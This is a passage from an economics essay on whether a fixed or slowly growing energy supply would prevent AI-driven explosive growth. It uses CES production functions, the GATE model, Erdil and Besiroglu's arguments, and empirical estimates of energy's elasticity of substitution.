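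| 0.1 | 512 times | 15 | 47 times |
| 0.2 | 16 times | 7 | 650 times |
| 0.3 | 5 times | 4 | 2 × 10^15 times |

With μ = 0.3, growth is still technically hyperbolic, but output would have to increase two-quadrillion-fold for the growth rate to double, so in practice growth would be steady. A fixed factor can therefore remove most of the acceleration well before μ reaches 0.32.

For energy, F should include only what investment cannot increase, such as oil in the ground or windy land, and not the rigs and turbines. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources of all kinds receive less than 5% of income, which suggests a μ of at most 0.05 for energy. A fixed resource hardly matters at that value, since growth would stay above 30% for three decades even with constant technology.

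But this reassuring result depends on a generous assumption about how easily other inputs can replace energy. Suppose F is the world's energy supply, it never grows, and μ is 0.05. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, raising output tenfold would take 11.3 times as much of everything else, compared with 10 times if energy also grew tenfold. So 13% more machines and AI workers would make up for having only a tenth of the energy per unit of output. If σ were below 1, the fixed energy supply would limit output far more.

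### How much room the Earth has

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop output from rising, but ask whether it would do so soon enough to prevent explosive growth. For energy, they compare the 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight hitting the Earth with world consumption of 4 × 10^13 watts, which leaves room for a 1,000-fold expansion. For land, they note that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That leaves room for a 67-fold expansion, which they round to 100-fold.

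Erdil and Besiroglu's energy figures need correcting, though the corrections help their case. World energy supply is now 19 terawatts, or 1.9 × 10^13 watts, about half of what they assume. Their figure for sunlight is too low. *GATE* uses 5 × 10^24 joules a year, or 1.6 × 10^17 watts, which is almost four times as much. With both corrections, the Earth receives more than 8,000 times as much energy as people use. Erdil and Besiroglu give a similar ratio elsewhere in their paper, where they say that humanity uses about 0.01% of incoming sunlight.

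If resource use rises in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would use up even this much room within a few decades. The last column of the next table shows how long energy supply, growing at its 2025 rate, would take to reach each limit.

| Limit | Multiple of present use | Years at 30% growth | Years at 1.7% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of sunlight, as in GATE | 83 | 17 | 262 |
| Land, according to Erdil and Besiroglu | 100 | 18 | – |
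| Energy, according to Erdil and Besiroglu | 1,000 | 26 | 410 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,300 | 34 | 536 |

Efficiency gains would delay these dates, but not by much. If energy use and output kept the relationship they have had over the past 75 years, an 83-fold rise in energy use would support a 670-fold rise in output. With output growing 30% a year, energy use would take 25 years to rise that much, instead of the 17 years it would take if it grew as fast as output.

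Definitions of explosive growth require only that annual growth pass 30%, so a short burst is enough. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth could still become explosive within a 100-fold limit, provided that the economy took no more than 20 years to automate fully. A 100-fold rise in output over 20 years averages 26% growth a year, so 18 years would be a more accurate maximum. With either figure, their argument supports the limited conclusion that the Earth's resources are large enough for more than a decade of explosive growth.

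They also estimate the chance of a bottleneck from history alone. Growth rates have risen by a factor of about 30 since the beginning of agriculture, or 1.5 powers of ten. In that time, they count one factor that stopped the acceleration, which was population growth. To estimate the chance that another would appear before growth speeds up by a further power of ten, they use a version of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting events from a short record:

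1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

This calculation is based on a single past bottleneck, and the same rule would give 64% if we counted two. The calculation also covers bottlenecks of every kind, so we can't use it to estimate how likely energy is to be the bottleneck.

After considering energy, land and capital individually, Erdil and Besiroglu lower their estimate and judge it "unlikely" (10–33% on their scale) that inputs like these will block explosive growth. They consider it "very unlikely" (1–10%) that fundamental physical limits will do so.

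### Waste heat and solar panels

An economy could not use all the energy that table allows without heating the Earth uncomfortably. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates about the same amount to space. If nuclear reactors added 1,600 terawatts, the planet would have to radiate 1.3% more. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the Earth's absolute temperature would rise by about a third of a percent, or roughly 1°C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would add to this warming. A 1,000-fold expansion of today's energy supply, to 19,000 terawatts, would cause about 10°C of warming before feedbacks.

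The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in about 400 years, whatever the source of the energy. The discussion site MetaFilter quotes him in *Energy and Human Ambitions on a Finite Planet* (2022). Energy use would increase 9,000-fold over those 400 years. At 30% growth a year, the same increase would take only 35 years.

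Murphy's result does not apply to solar panels on the ground in the same way, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But solar panels need space. Trammell and Korinek's comparison of human energy use with sunlight implies that around 95,000 terawatts reach the Earth's surface. If panels turn a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity, they would have to cover the entire planet, oceans included, to supply 19,000 terawatts, or about 43 million square kilometres to supply 1,600 terawatts. The smaller area is still more than 40% of the habitable land in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, though deserts and oceans could hold many of the panels.

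The limits on energy and land are therefore linked, since an economy that relied on solar power would use up land to get energy. For an economy confined to the Earth, something like GATE's 1% of sunlight seems a more realistic limit than a 1,000-fold expansion, and it would still allow 17 years of growth at 30% a year. Moving computers and solar panels into space would avoid both limits, but neither GATE nor Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation includes this.

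### How fast supply can grow

The size of the energy limit determines how far output can rise, but not how fast. An economy with room for a 1,000-fold expansion will not reach 30% annual growth if it can build power stations at only a tenth of the rate that growth requires.

The necessary rate, 30% a year, is far beyond recent experience. World energy supply rose by 10 exajoules in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. A 30% increase would have been 180 exajoules. The annual increase would then keep growing, and in the final year before reaching 1,600 terawatts, the world would have to add about 370 terawatts, or nearly 20 times its entire supply today. Solar energy did grow by 30% in 2025, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), but it started from a small base.

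Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a broader case against rapid accumulation in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He argues that explosive growth follows trivially once a model lets the economy accumulate workers without limit, but he expects each additional worker to be worth less in reality. His example is Qatar, where employers can draw on a nearly unlimited supply of migrants, so an extra worker produces very little.

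In Erdil and Besiroglu's models, however, the economy accumulates machines and buildings along with workers, so each new worker has as much to work with as the last. The value of extra workers falls only if some important input fails to keep up, as F does in GATE. Hammond's objection therefore holds only if there is a specific bottleneck, and he does not argue that it is energy. He doubts that growth could stay at 30% even with cheap fusion power.

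Hammond also expects the returns to research, λ/φ, to fall from 0.32 towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. This would be a more serious problem because it would lower the threshold for μ by the same amount. If λ/φ fell to 0.04, natural resources with a 5% share of income would be enough to prevent hyperbolic growth. But he doesn't estimate how far or how fast the returns would fall, and the evidence he cites, that ideas are getting harder to find, is already the basis for the 0.32 figure.

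Hammond's point about speed is stronger. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that an economy with AI to help it build would only have to double China's peak growth rate of 15%. Hammond replies that China was growing from a much lower base and could copy technology and buy equipment from richer countries, whereas the world as a whole cannot import power stations.

Though they do not mention Hammond, Erdil and Besiroglu address slow construction in an appendix. They assume that actual investment lags behind the money set aside for it, with an average delay of D years. Their equations reduce to a simple relationship between the growth rate g and the rate G that the economy would achieve without delays:

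g + D·g² = G

| Average delay | Growth if G is 30% | G needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 1 year | 24% | 39% |
| 2 years | 21% | 48% |
| 5 years | 16% | 75% |
| 10 years | 13% | 120% |

Erdil and Besiroglu think a delay of a few years is most likely. They calculate that it could reduce growth to about 60% of what it would otherwise be, and say that this can safely be ignored given the other uncertainties. Ignoring it is reasonable if AI would otherwise produce growth of 75% or more. But their simple model with $15,000 AI workers gives only about 30% growth at a saving rate of 20%, and a delay of two years would reduce that to 21%. That would still transform the world, but it is well short of their definition of explosive growth.

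GATE represents the same difficulty as a cost. The faster the economy expands its stock of capital, the more it pays for each unit:

total cost = I + a·I²/(2K)

I is the value of the new capital at normal prices, and a is a parameter with a default of one year. To grow by 30% a year and replace the 6.5% of capital that wears out, the economy would pay 18% more than the normal price. Epoch AI's researchers cite some estimates of a as high as ten years. Users can't select a value that high, but it would make the economy pay 2.8 times the normal price.

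Costs rise much more steeply for chips, because GATE assumes that chip factories are especially hard to expand. With the default parameters and a starting stock of 10^28 FLOP a year, increasing investment from $200 billion to $25 trillion raises the growth rate of the chip stock only about fivefold. But power stations and grids are part of K, so in GATE's default runs the economy can expand them by 30% a year for the same 18% premium as offices or warehouses.

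## What changes when energy is a complement

Under the Cobb-Douglas function, enough machines can always make up for missing energy, but this isn't true if energy is a complement. A fixed energy supply then limits output. The limit depends mostly on σ, and modest differences in σ change it enormously.

### The ceiling on output

Let K stand for everything that investment can build, with ordinary capital and automated labour combined. E is the energy supply per year, and B is the state of energy-augmenting technology, so B·E is the effective energy supply. Measuring every quantity relative to today, so that each starts at 1, the CES function is

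Y = [(1 − s)·K^ρ + s·(B·E)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With these units, s is energy's cost share today. The examples below use 6%, roughly the cost of supplying the world's energy as a share of output.

1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. K^ρ then shrinks towards zero as K grows, but it always stays positive, so the sum in brackets is always greater than s·(B·E)^ρ.
2. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, is negative too, so a larger sum in brackets means less output. Output must therefore stay below s^(1/ρ)·B·E, which is the same as (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))·B·E. If B and E are fixed, this is a finite ceiling that no amount of K can raise.
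3. In a competitive economy, energy's cost share is the energy term divided by the whole sum in brackets. As K^ρ vanishes, only the energy term remains, and the share tends to 100%.
4. Output growth is the average of the growth rates of K and B·E, weighted by their cost shares. If K keeps outgrowing B·E, the weight on K tends to zero, and output growth tends to the growth of energy supply plus that of energy-augmenting progress.

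The table shows what happens if energy supply and energy technology never change.

| σ | Output with 10 times the K | Output with 100 times the K | Ceiling | Energy's cost share at 10 and 100 times the K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | nearly 100% in both cases |
| 0.5 | 6.5 times | 14.4 times | 16.7 times | 39% and 86% |
| 0.8 | 8.3 times | 61 times | 77,000 times | 10% and 17% |
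| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.7 times | 76 times | none | 6% and 6% |

How tightly energy limits output depends on the value of σ, not just on whether energy is a complement. Energy is a complement at σ = 0.8, but the ceiling on output is so high that some other limit would surely come first, and a hundredfold increase in K raises output almost as much as under Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0.2, output can barely double.

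Growth would stop accelerating well before output reached the ceiling. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, growth is hyperbolic only while inputs that cannot accumulate make up less than about 32% of costs. If energy's share starts at 6%, it passes 32% once output per unit of effective energy has risen by a factor of (0.32/0.06)^(σ/(1−σ)). This factor is 1.5 at σ = 0.2, 5.3 at σ = 0.5, and about 800 at σ = 0.8.

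### When energy supply also grows

A fixed energy supply is an extreme assumption. Suppose instead that K grows by 30% a year and energy supply by 3%, with σ = 0.5 and no energy-augmenting progress.

| Year | Output relative to today | Energy's cost share | Output growth over the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6% | 28% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 17% | 24% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 40% | 18% |
| 15 | 18 | 68% | 10% |
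| 20 | 26 | 87% | 6% |
| 30 | 40 | 99% | 3% |

For the first five years, this economy looks much like one without an energy problem. Growth then falls quickly, and by year 30 it is close to the 3% growth rate of energy supply.

The 30% annual growth in K is an assumption made for illustration. By year 20, K has grown 190-fold but output only 26-fold, so output per unit of K is about a seventh of its original level. To keep K growing at 30%, the economy would have to invest more than seven times the share of output it invested in year 0. If that share started at 20%, it would have to exceed 140%, which is impossible. Growth in K would therefore slow too, and output would be lower than the table shows.

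The result also depends on how fast energy supply grows. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), a simulation of the world's energy resources, assumes that energy demand grows by 15% a year in its AI scenarios and 2% in the others. If supply in the example grew by 15% instead of 3%, output would still be growing by 23% in year 20. Energy supply would then be 16 times today's level, or about 310 terawatts. We can't infer from the simulation whether supply could grow that fast, because the modellers chose both demand growth rates as constants.

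### Energy as the slowest essential task

The same mathematics underlies the best-known argument against an AI growth explosion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to tasks that only people can do. Jones and Tonetti model the long run of an economy in which people must always do some tasks, say 5%. Machines eventually become so plentiful that the other 95% no longer matter for growth, and output grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti assume people improve by 0.5% a year.

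Energy can take the place of those last human tasks. K then represents all the automated tasks, and effective energy is the input that lags behind. A human weak link disappears once a machine can do the job, but energy remains in the production function even after full automation. Even if robots run a power station without any staff, the rest of the economy still needs the electricity.

For this reason, energy could matter most in scenarios where labour is no longer a bottleneck. A reply to Jones and Tonetti on the blog Bayesian Investor predicts that the weak links after 2030 will mostly be things like energy limits, not human labour. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth cannot accelerate much until nearly all the weak links are gone. If he is right, one persistent weak link is enough to hold growth back, whether or not it involves people.

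Economists who accept this logic for labour do not always apply it to energy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats labour as a bottleneck when it is a complement to capital, but assumes there will be enough energy to avoid a similar bottleneck because investment can resolve some of these constraints. That assumption may be true, but the model does not test it.

The tightness of the constraint would again depend on σ. The March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses 0.3, based largely on studies of capital and labour. If energy were equally hard to replace, a 6% share would limit output to 3.3 times today's level. There is no particular reason to expect σ for energy to be the same, though, so estimates for energy itself matter a good deal.

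### Why a small cost share proves little

Trammell and Korinek doubt that a fixed input will halt growth in the foreseeable future, because natural resources receive a small share of income that is not noticeably rising. They therefore concentrate on the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the steady growth rate equals the rate of technical progress divided by the fixed factor's share of income. If that share is 5%, growth is 20 times the rate of technical progress. In an economy where only capital can accumulate and capital receives a third of income, growth is 1.5 times that rate, so automation would still raise growth more than tenfold.

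The multiplier stays at 20 only while energy's share stays at 5%. If σ is below 1, the share rises as machines accumulate, and the multiplier falls towards 1. We can't tell from today's share which case we are in, because all four economies in the first table start with the same 6%.

Hulten's theorem, the formal basis for judging an industry's importance by its sales relative to GDP, holds only for small changes. Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 after a series of supply disruptions, according to *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025). A shock of the same size would therefore have done about four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) finds that allowing for such changes in sales share almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world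 output.

Energy's importance depends on how its share of spending responds to scarcity. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* contrasts electricity with Walmart. If electricity becomes scarce, spending on it rises sharply because customers have few alternatives. If Walmart runs into trouble, its share of sales falls because customers shop elsewhere. A loss of electricity should also affect output more than a gain. With σ = 0.5 and a 6% share, halving energy supply lowers output by 5.7% in the CES formula, while doubling it raises output by 3.1%. With σ = 0.2, the loss is 15% and the gain is 1.5%.

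Computers show the reverse effect, in which an input becomes abundant and its share of income falls. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. A small or falling share can therefore mean that an input has been plentiful rather than dispensable. The same may be true of energy, because its supply has grown for decades.

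Trammell and Korinek observe that the resource share has not been rising, which is better evidence than its low level. Over the past 75 years, output grew 14-fold and energy use grew sixfold. At σ = 0.5 and without energy-augmenting progress, energy's share would have more than doubled. If it did not, either energy is easier to replace than σ = 0.5 implies, or energy-augmenting progress offset the increase. The two explanations have very different implications for explosive growth, because under the second, that progress would have to keep up with an economy growing ten times as fast.

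### How far energy-augmenting progress could help

Output per unit of energy has risen by about 1.1% a year over those 75 years. Some of the gain came from replacing energy with equipment and from changes in what the economy produces, so energy-augmenting progress may have been slower. To sustain 30% growth in the long run with energy supply growing by 3%, B would have to rise by 26% a year.

AI might speed up growth in B, and energy scarcity would strengthen the incentive to use it that way. Trammell and Korinek note that when one input holds back output, technology that augments that input tends to be the most profitable kind to develop. A 1% gain in B raises output by 0.06% when energy accounts for 6% of costs, but by 0.87% when it accounts for 87%. A rising energy share would therefore draw research towards saving energy, and an automated economy could have a great many researchers to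 do that work.

The semi-endogenous growth model gives a rough idea of how much they could achieve, if research improves B in the same way as it improves A. Near the ceiling, output is proportional to B·E, and so is research spending if the economy devotes a constant fraction of output to it. Writing g for growth rates, steady progress then requires φ·g_B = λ·(g_B + g_E), so

g_B = g_E·(λ/φ)/(1 − λ/φ)

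With a λ/φ of 0.32, the American estimate, B grows about half as fast as energy supply, and output grows about 1.5 times as fast as energy supply. If energy supply grows by 3% a year, output grows by 4.4%. For output to grow by 30% a year, energy supply would have to grow by about 20% a year. Trammell and Korinek derive the same relationship, with labour in place of energy, for an economy in which research is automated but labour is still the bottleneck.

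This result could be too pessimistic, because λ/φ varies widely between fields. Trammell and Korinek calculate a value of about 5 for semiconductors, whose efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months with only slow growth in the number of researchers. At any value above 1, progress would accelerate until it reached a physical limit.

Heavy industry is already close to those limits. Separating a tonne of iron from oxygen takes at least 7 gigajoules by any process, and steelworks now use roughly 20 gigajoules per tonne of steel, so a perfect process would save about two-thirds of that energy. Computing has more room to improve, perhaps 200-fold by the 16-bit figures in *GATE*, but chips cannot replace furnaces or lorries.

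If B has a limit, energy-augmenting progress can raise the ceiling on output but not remove it. With a fixed energy supply and σ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in B would lift the ceiling from 16.7 to 167 times today's output. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that ceiling in under 20 years. At σ = 0.2, the same rise in B would put the ceiling at 20 times today's output, which the economy would reach in under 12 years.

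B includes more than physical efficiency. GDP measures value, and a better medicine or a better-designed building can be worth more without using more energy. No law of physics limits the value people can get from a joule, so output per unit of energy is not limited to the threefold rise in the iron example.

### Goods that use little energy

People could also spend more of their income on things that need little energy, such as software, advice and entertainment. The economy might then keep growing even if steel production did not.

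The formula already accounts for part of this reply. If energy becomes expensive, energy-intensive goods do too, and people buy fewer of them. In a model of the whole economy, σ includes this response as well as factories' ability to make the same goods with less energy. If someone takes σ from national data and then adds a shift in spending as a separate way around the energy limit, they count some of the same substitution twice.

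Aghion and colleagues explain why spending might even shift away from low-energy goods. When goods are complements, those whose output grows fastest become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them. This has happened to both agriculture and manufacturing in rich countries. If AI made low-energy goods abundant, their share of spending could fall too.

Suppose low-energy goods start with half of all spending and grow by 30% a year, while energy-intensive goods grow by 3%. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two.

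| Elasticity between the goods | Low-energy goods' share of spending after 10 years | Growth at the start | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 76% | 16% | 23% |

At an elasticity of 2, the reply holds and growth approaches 30%. At 0.5, low-energy goods become plentiful and then add little to growth. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how readily people would accept more films and software in place of housing, food and travel. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) is sceptical, arguing that even an infinite number of entertainment channels would leave energy and physical goods scarce.

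Neither row of the table allows for the possibility that tastes could change as people get richer. Someone with three houses may not want a fourth, whatever the price, and might spend the next million on medical research. Such a shift toward low-energy goods would help growth without relying on a high elasticity. But goods that need little energy now may need more in an automated economy. A human adviser runs on about 100 watts of food energy, whereas an AI worker at today's efficiency would use roughly a kilowatt of electricity.

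### A burst before the ceiling

Even with a ceiling, growth can be explosive for a short time. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument about tasks that AI cannot do. If a tenth of tasks resist automation and σ is 0.5, making the other tasks essentially free raises output 100-fold. If that happened within a decade or so, growth would very likely be explosive during that period.

Their arithmetic gives a smaller gain when energy is the bottleneck. A factor of ten in the 100-fold gain comes from moving all the workers into the tasks that still need them. An economy cannot turn spare workers into energy in the same way without building an energy industry for them to work in. If the energy supply is fixed and energy makes up 10% of costs, the gain at σ = 0.5 would therefore be tenfold.

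A tenfold gain can still include a burst of rapid growth if machines multiply fast enough. Suppose that K grows by 60% a year, energy's share starts at 6%, and neither energy supply nor B ever rises. At σ = 0.5, output grows by more than 30% a year for five years, by which time it is 6.7 times as large. Growth stays above 30% for 21 years at σ = 0.8, but for only one year at σ = 0.2.

If the economy instead invests a constant fraction of its output, K's growth slows as energy becomes scarce. At σ = 0.5, with K initially growing at 60% and no depreciation, explosive growth lasts four years and output rises 4.3-fold. So even with a fixed energy supply, growth could be explosive as Erdil and Besiroglu define it, though without the hundredfold or thousandfold expansion that "explosive" suggests.

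A burst also requires a fast start. If K grows by only 30%, output growth never reaches 30%, even in the first year. A slow build-up would give the energy industry longer to expand but would require far more expansion before the explosion began. At σ = 0.5, a hyperbolic economy that took 120 years and a 10,000-fold rise in output to reach 30% growth would need effective energy to rise at least 600-fold, or an average of 5.5% a year. Recent growth in energy supply and the long-run gain in output per unit of energy add up to only about 2.5% a year.

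## What the evidence says about replacing energy

Published estimates of σ between energy and other inputs run from almost zero to slightly above one, and they imply very different limits on an automated economy. If energy supply never grew and energy began at 6% of costs, output could rise only 8% above today's level with a σ of 0.026, but would have no ceiling with a σ of 1.06. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different lengths of time. Within a month, a factory has to run the machines it already has, but over decades it can replace them with machines that need less energy, including ones not yet invented.

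### Replacing energy within a year

Economists usually infer σ from how energy's share of costs changes with the price of energy. The share stays constant if σ = 1 but rises almost in proportion to the price if σ is near zero.

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) found in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* that American spending on fossil fuels behaves as if σ were near zero. This spending was about 3% of national income in 1949, jumped with the oil price in the 1970s, fell steeply between 1981 and the late 1990s, and then rose again.

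*Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), an early version, sets out their method in full. They use a CES function of two inputs, fossil energy and a Cobb-Douglas combination of capital and labour. For any assumed σ, the data on output, inputs and cost shares imply a history of energy-augmenting technology. A σ near one implies that this technology swings sharply whenever the oil price moves, which is hard to believe. So they look for the σ that makes technical progress smoothest, and get 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127. Their later estimate, which they reuse in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), is 0.02.

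A weakness of this approach is that energy prices and energy use affect each other, and a boom can raise both. Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, avoid this problem by using only price changes caused by oil supply disruptions or news about oil supply, which American technology is unlikely to have caused. They estimate σ at 0.026, with alternative specifications giving values between 0.006 and 0.045. The estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but one is well outside its margin of error.

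### Replacing energy over decades

Energy's cost share did not drift far as the economy grew, as it should have if σ had stayed near zero permanently. Hassler and colleagues attribute this to research into energy-saving technology. Between 1949 and 1973, energy use per American worker rose in step with output per worker, and energy-augmenting technology barely improved. Then fuel became expensive, the technology improved quickly, and energy use per worker fell. Effective energy kept pace with output in both periods.

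In Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's model, a fixed number of researchers can work either on saving energy or on making capital and labour more productive. With their estimated parameters, putting every researcher on energy would improve energy-augmenting technology by 19% a year, whereas putting them all on capital and labour would improve capital- and labour-augmenting technology by only 1.6%. In the 2019 version, they conclude that fossil energy's long-run cost share would settle a little below 10%, but would reach 100% without energy-saving innovation.

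That prediction shouldn't carry much weight in a forecast, because the model's long-run energy share changed from about half to under a tenth between versions of the paper. In the 2012 version, Hassler and colleagues read the historical record as showing that an extra point of energy-saving progress reduced progress elsewhere by about one point. Researchers would then be indifferent between the two kinds of progress only if energy made up about half of all costs, so the long-run share came out near 50%.

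Even the favourable parameters would not produce explosive growth by themselves. With σ near zero, effective energy has to grow about as fast as output. If energy-augmenting technology improved at the model's maximum of 19% a year, energy supply would still have to grow by 9% a year to support 30% growth, and all researchers would be working on that technology, with none left to improve anything else. AI could add researchers, a possibility the model excludes. But the 19% is also an extrapolation, well beyond any rate the economy has sustained.

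Känzig and Williamson find that energy price shocks explain only about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology at an eight-year horizon, which is another reason for caution about how much scarcity alone can achieve. They attribute most of the rest to advances unrelated to prices, such as those from government efficiency programmes. They also find that expensive energy slows other kinds of innovation.

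How quickly an economy can become more energy-efficient depends partly on how quickly it replaces old machines. Casey (2017) captures both short-run and long-run substitution with a "putty-clay" model, in which a firm can choose how much energy a machine will need before installing it, but not afterwards. In this model, an economy growing explosively would adapt unusually quickly, because most of its machines would be new. If 6.5% of capital wears out each year and the stock grows by 3% a year, 62% of the capital in use is more than five years old. If the stock grows by 30% a year, only 19% is. Faster turnover spreads efficient designs, but those designs still have to be invented.

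*Technology and Energy Substitution* (Çakır Melek and Orak, 2023) reports the highest of these estimates, a σ of 1.06, which is not statistically distinguishable from one. The estimate comes from comparing how much the American economy spent on equipment and on fossil energy with the quantities it used. In those data, the stock of equipment grew about 80-fold over 56 years, yet the fossil share of income fluctuated between 1% and 8% with no clear trend.

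However, their production function has no separate term for energy-augmenting progress, so better technology can show up as a higher σ. They say that what others measure as energy-saving progress may partly be a change in how well equipment replaces energy. *Substitution Elasticities in a CES Production Framework*, a working paper by Koesler and Schymura, cites the economist Wilfred Salter, who wrote in 1966 that it was "simply a matter of words" whether to call such techniques inventions or substitution. The distinction matters in a growth model, because a modeller who takes σ = 1.06 from this regression and then adds energy-augmenting progress counts some of the same savings twice.

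Stern and Kander (2012), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, do separate the two, using Swedish records that include firewood, food for workers and fodder for animals. They estimate σ at about 0.64 to 0.69, and think this might be a little high. The value of the energy Sweden used fell from around 90% of GDP in 1800 to just over 10% in 2000. In their simulation, if the country had never used more energy than it did in 1800, income per head in 2000 would have been 42% of its actual level.

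Estimates for single industries vary too. Koesler and Schymura (2015), in *Substitution Elasticities in a Constant Elasticity of Substitution Framework*, fitted CES functions for 35 industries. In their working paper, they reject both the assumption that inputs are irreplaceable and the Cobb-Douglas assumption that σ is one for most of these industries. Their estimate for mining is 0.42, with a wide margin of error. It measures how easily mines can replace the energy they consume, so it isn't an estimate for the whole economy. Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, uses it to model energy production.

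| Study | Data | Energy, and what replaces it | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassler and colleagues | United States, yearly from 1949 | Fossil energy; capital and labour | 0.004, later 0.02 |
| Känzig and Williamson | United States, quarterly, 1976–2022 | Fossil energy; capital and labour | 0.026 |
| Koesler and Schymura, mining only | 40 countries and regions, yearly, 1995–2006 | All energy; capital and labour | 0.42 |
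| Stern and Kander | Sweden, yearly, 1853–1998 | All energy, including food and fodder; capital and labour | 0.64–0.69 |
| Çakır Melek and Orak | United States, yearly, 1963–2019 | Fossil energy; equipment | 1.06 |

### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it supplied about half of Germany's gas. That spring, German politicians and industrialists warned that losing it would wreck the economy. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues forecast instead that a sudden end to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. They assumed that replacing energy would be very hard, with elasticities of around 0.1 or less, but not impossible.

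Losing gas reduces output much less if gas is very hard to replace than if it is impossible to replace. An economy that spends 1% of its income on gas and loses a fifth of its gas supply would lose a fifth of its output if nothing could replace gas. In the CES formula, output would fall by about 10% with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.026, but by only 0.7% with σ = 0.1.

Russia stopped most deliveries by the end of that summer. German gas use fell by about a fifth over the following months, while GDP shrank by roughly half a percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals dropped sharply, but most other manufacturers kept operating. The forecast looks largely right in retrospect. Çakır Melek and Orak cite later work on the episode as evidence of how much substitution reduces the harm from a loss of supply.

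This episode is a poor guide, though, to σ for energy as a whole. German firms could burn oil or coal instead of gas, and import ammonia rather than make it. The country bought gas from elsewhere, and households turned down the heating in a mild winter. A world economy short of energy in general would have no foreign suppliers to turn to, so 0.1 is probably too high for a sudden shortage of all energy. The episode does show that a near-zero estimate can be badly wrong for a single fuel.

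### The dispute over energy's weight

Economists usually infer how strongly output responds to energy use from energy's share of costs, because a firm keeps buying energy until an extra dollar's worth adds only a dollar of output.

Reiner Kümmel and Robert Ayres, both physicists, and Benjamin Warr argue that energy's true weight in production is several times larger than its share of costs. They fit production functions to long runs of data on output, capital, labour and energy, instead of setting each input's weight equal to its cost share. Kümmel estimates that in industrial economies energy's weight is about a half and labour's is far below its cost share. Ayres and Warr count only the useful work that energy performs after conversion losses, and find that growth in useful work accounts for much of the economic growth that economists usually attribute to technical progress.

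The main objection to high estimates of energy's effect on output is that output, machinery and energy use all rose together over the 20th century, so it is hard to tell from a regression whether energy drove growth or growth drove energy use. The estimates also imply that firms are ignoring a large profit. At a 6% cost share, 1% more energy costs only 0.06% of output, yet it would raise output by 0.5%. Kümmel answers that firms can't simply add energy, because a machine already running at full capacity can't use more.

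The weakness of the standard view is its assumption that firms can vary each input separately. If machines and energy have to be used together, we can learn little from energy's cost share about what a large shortage would do. A model can capture this with a low elasticity of substitution (σ), without giving energy a large fixed weight, because extra energy then adds little output while a shortage reduces it greatly. This seems the better reading of the evidence, since it also explains why energy's cost share rises and falls with its price.

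Still, the dispute matters for explosive growth. If energy supply were fixed and energy's weight were a constant 0.5, the returns to everything else, β, would be 0.5. That is below the 0.68 needed for hyperbolic growth on Erdil and Besiroglu's numbers, so growth would not be explosive even in a Cobb-Douglas economy. If the economy could accumulate energy like any other input, a large weight would not have this effect.

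### Why estimates for capital and labour don't apply

Work on AI and growth sometimes uses a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ, taken from Michael Knoblach and colleagues' review of American studies. That range measures how easily capital replaces labour, so it isn't evidence about replacing energy. It would also be too wide to be much use. Applied to energy with a fixed supply and a 6% cost share, it would put the ceiling on output anywhere from 10 times to 150 million times today's level.

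AI could make labour easier to replace without making energy easier to replace. It is supposed to help machines take over workers' jobs, which would raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. But machines cannot replace the electricity that powers them. Capital replaces energy in other ways, through insulation, heat pumps and more efficient motors, and an advance in automation need not improve any of them. A model such as *GATE* also has no obvious place for an elasticity estimate for energy, since, as Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge, it offers little flexibility in how capital, labour tasks and fixed resources replace one another.

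### Electricity in the cost of computing

Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing leading AI models, with chips, other hardware and researchers' pay accounting for the rest.

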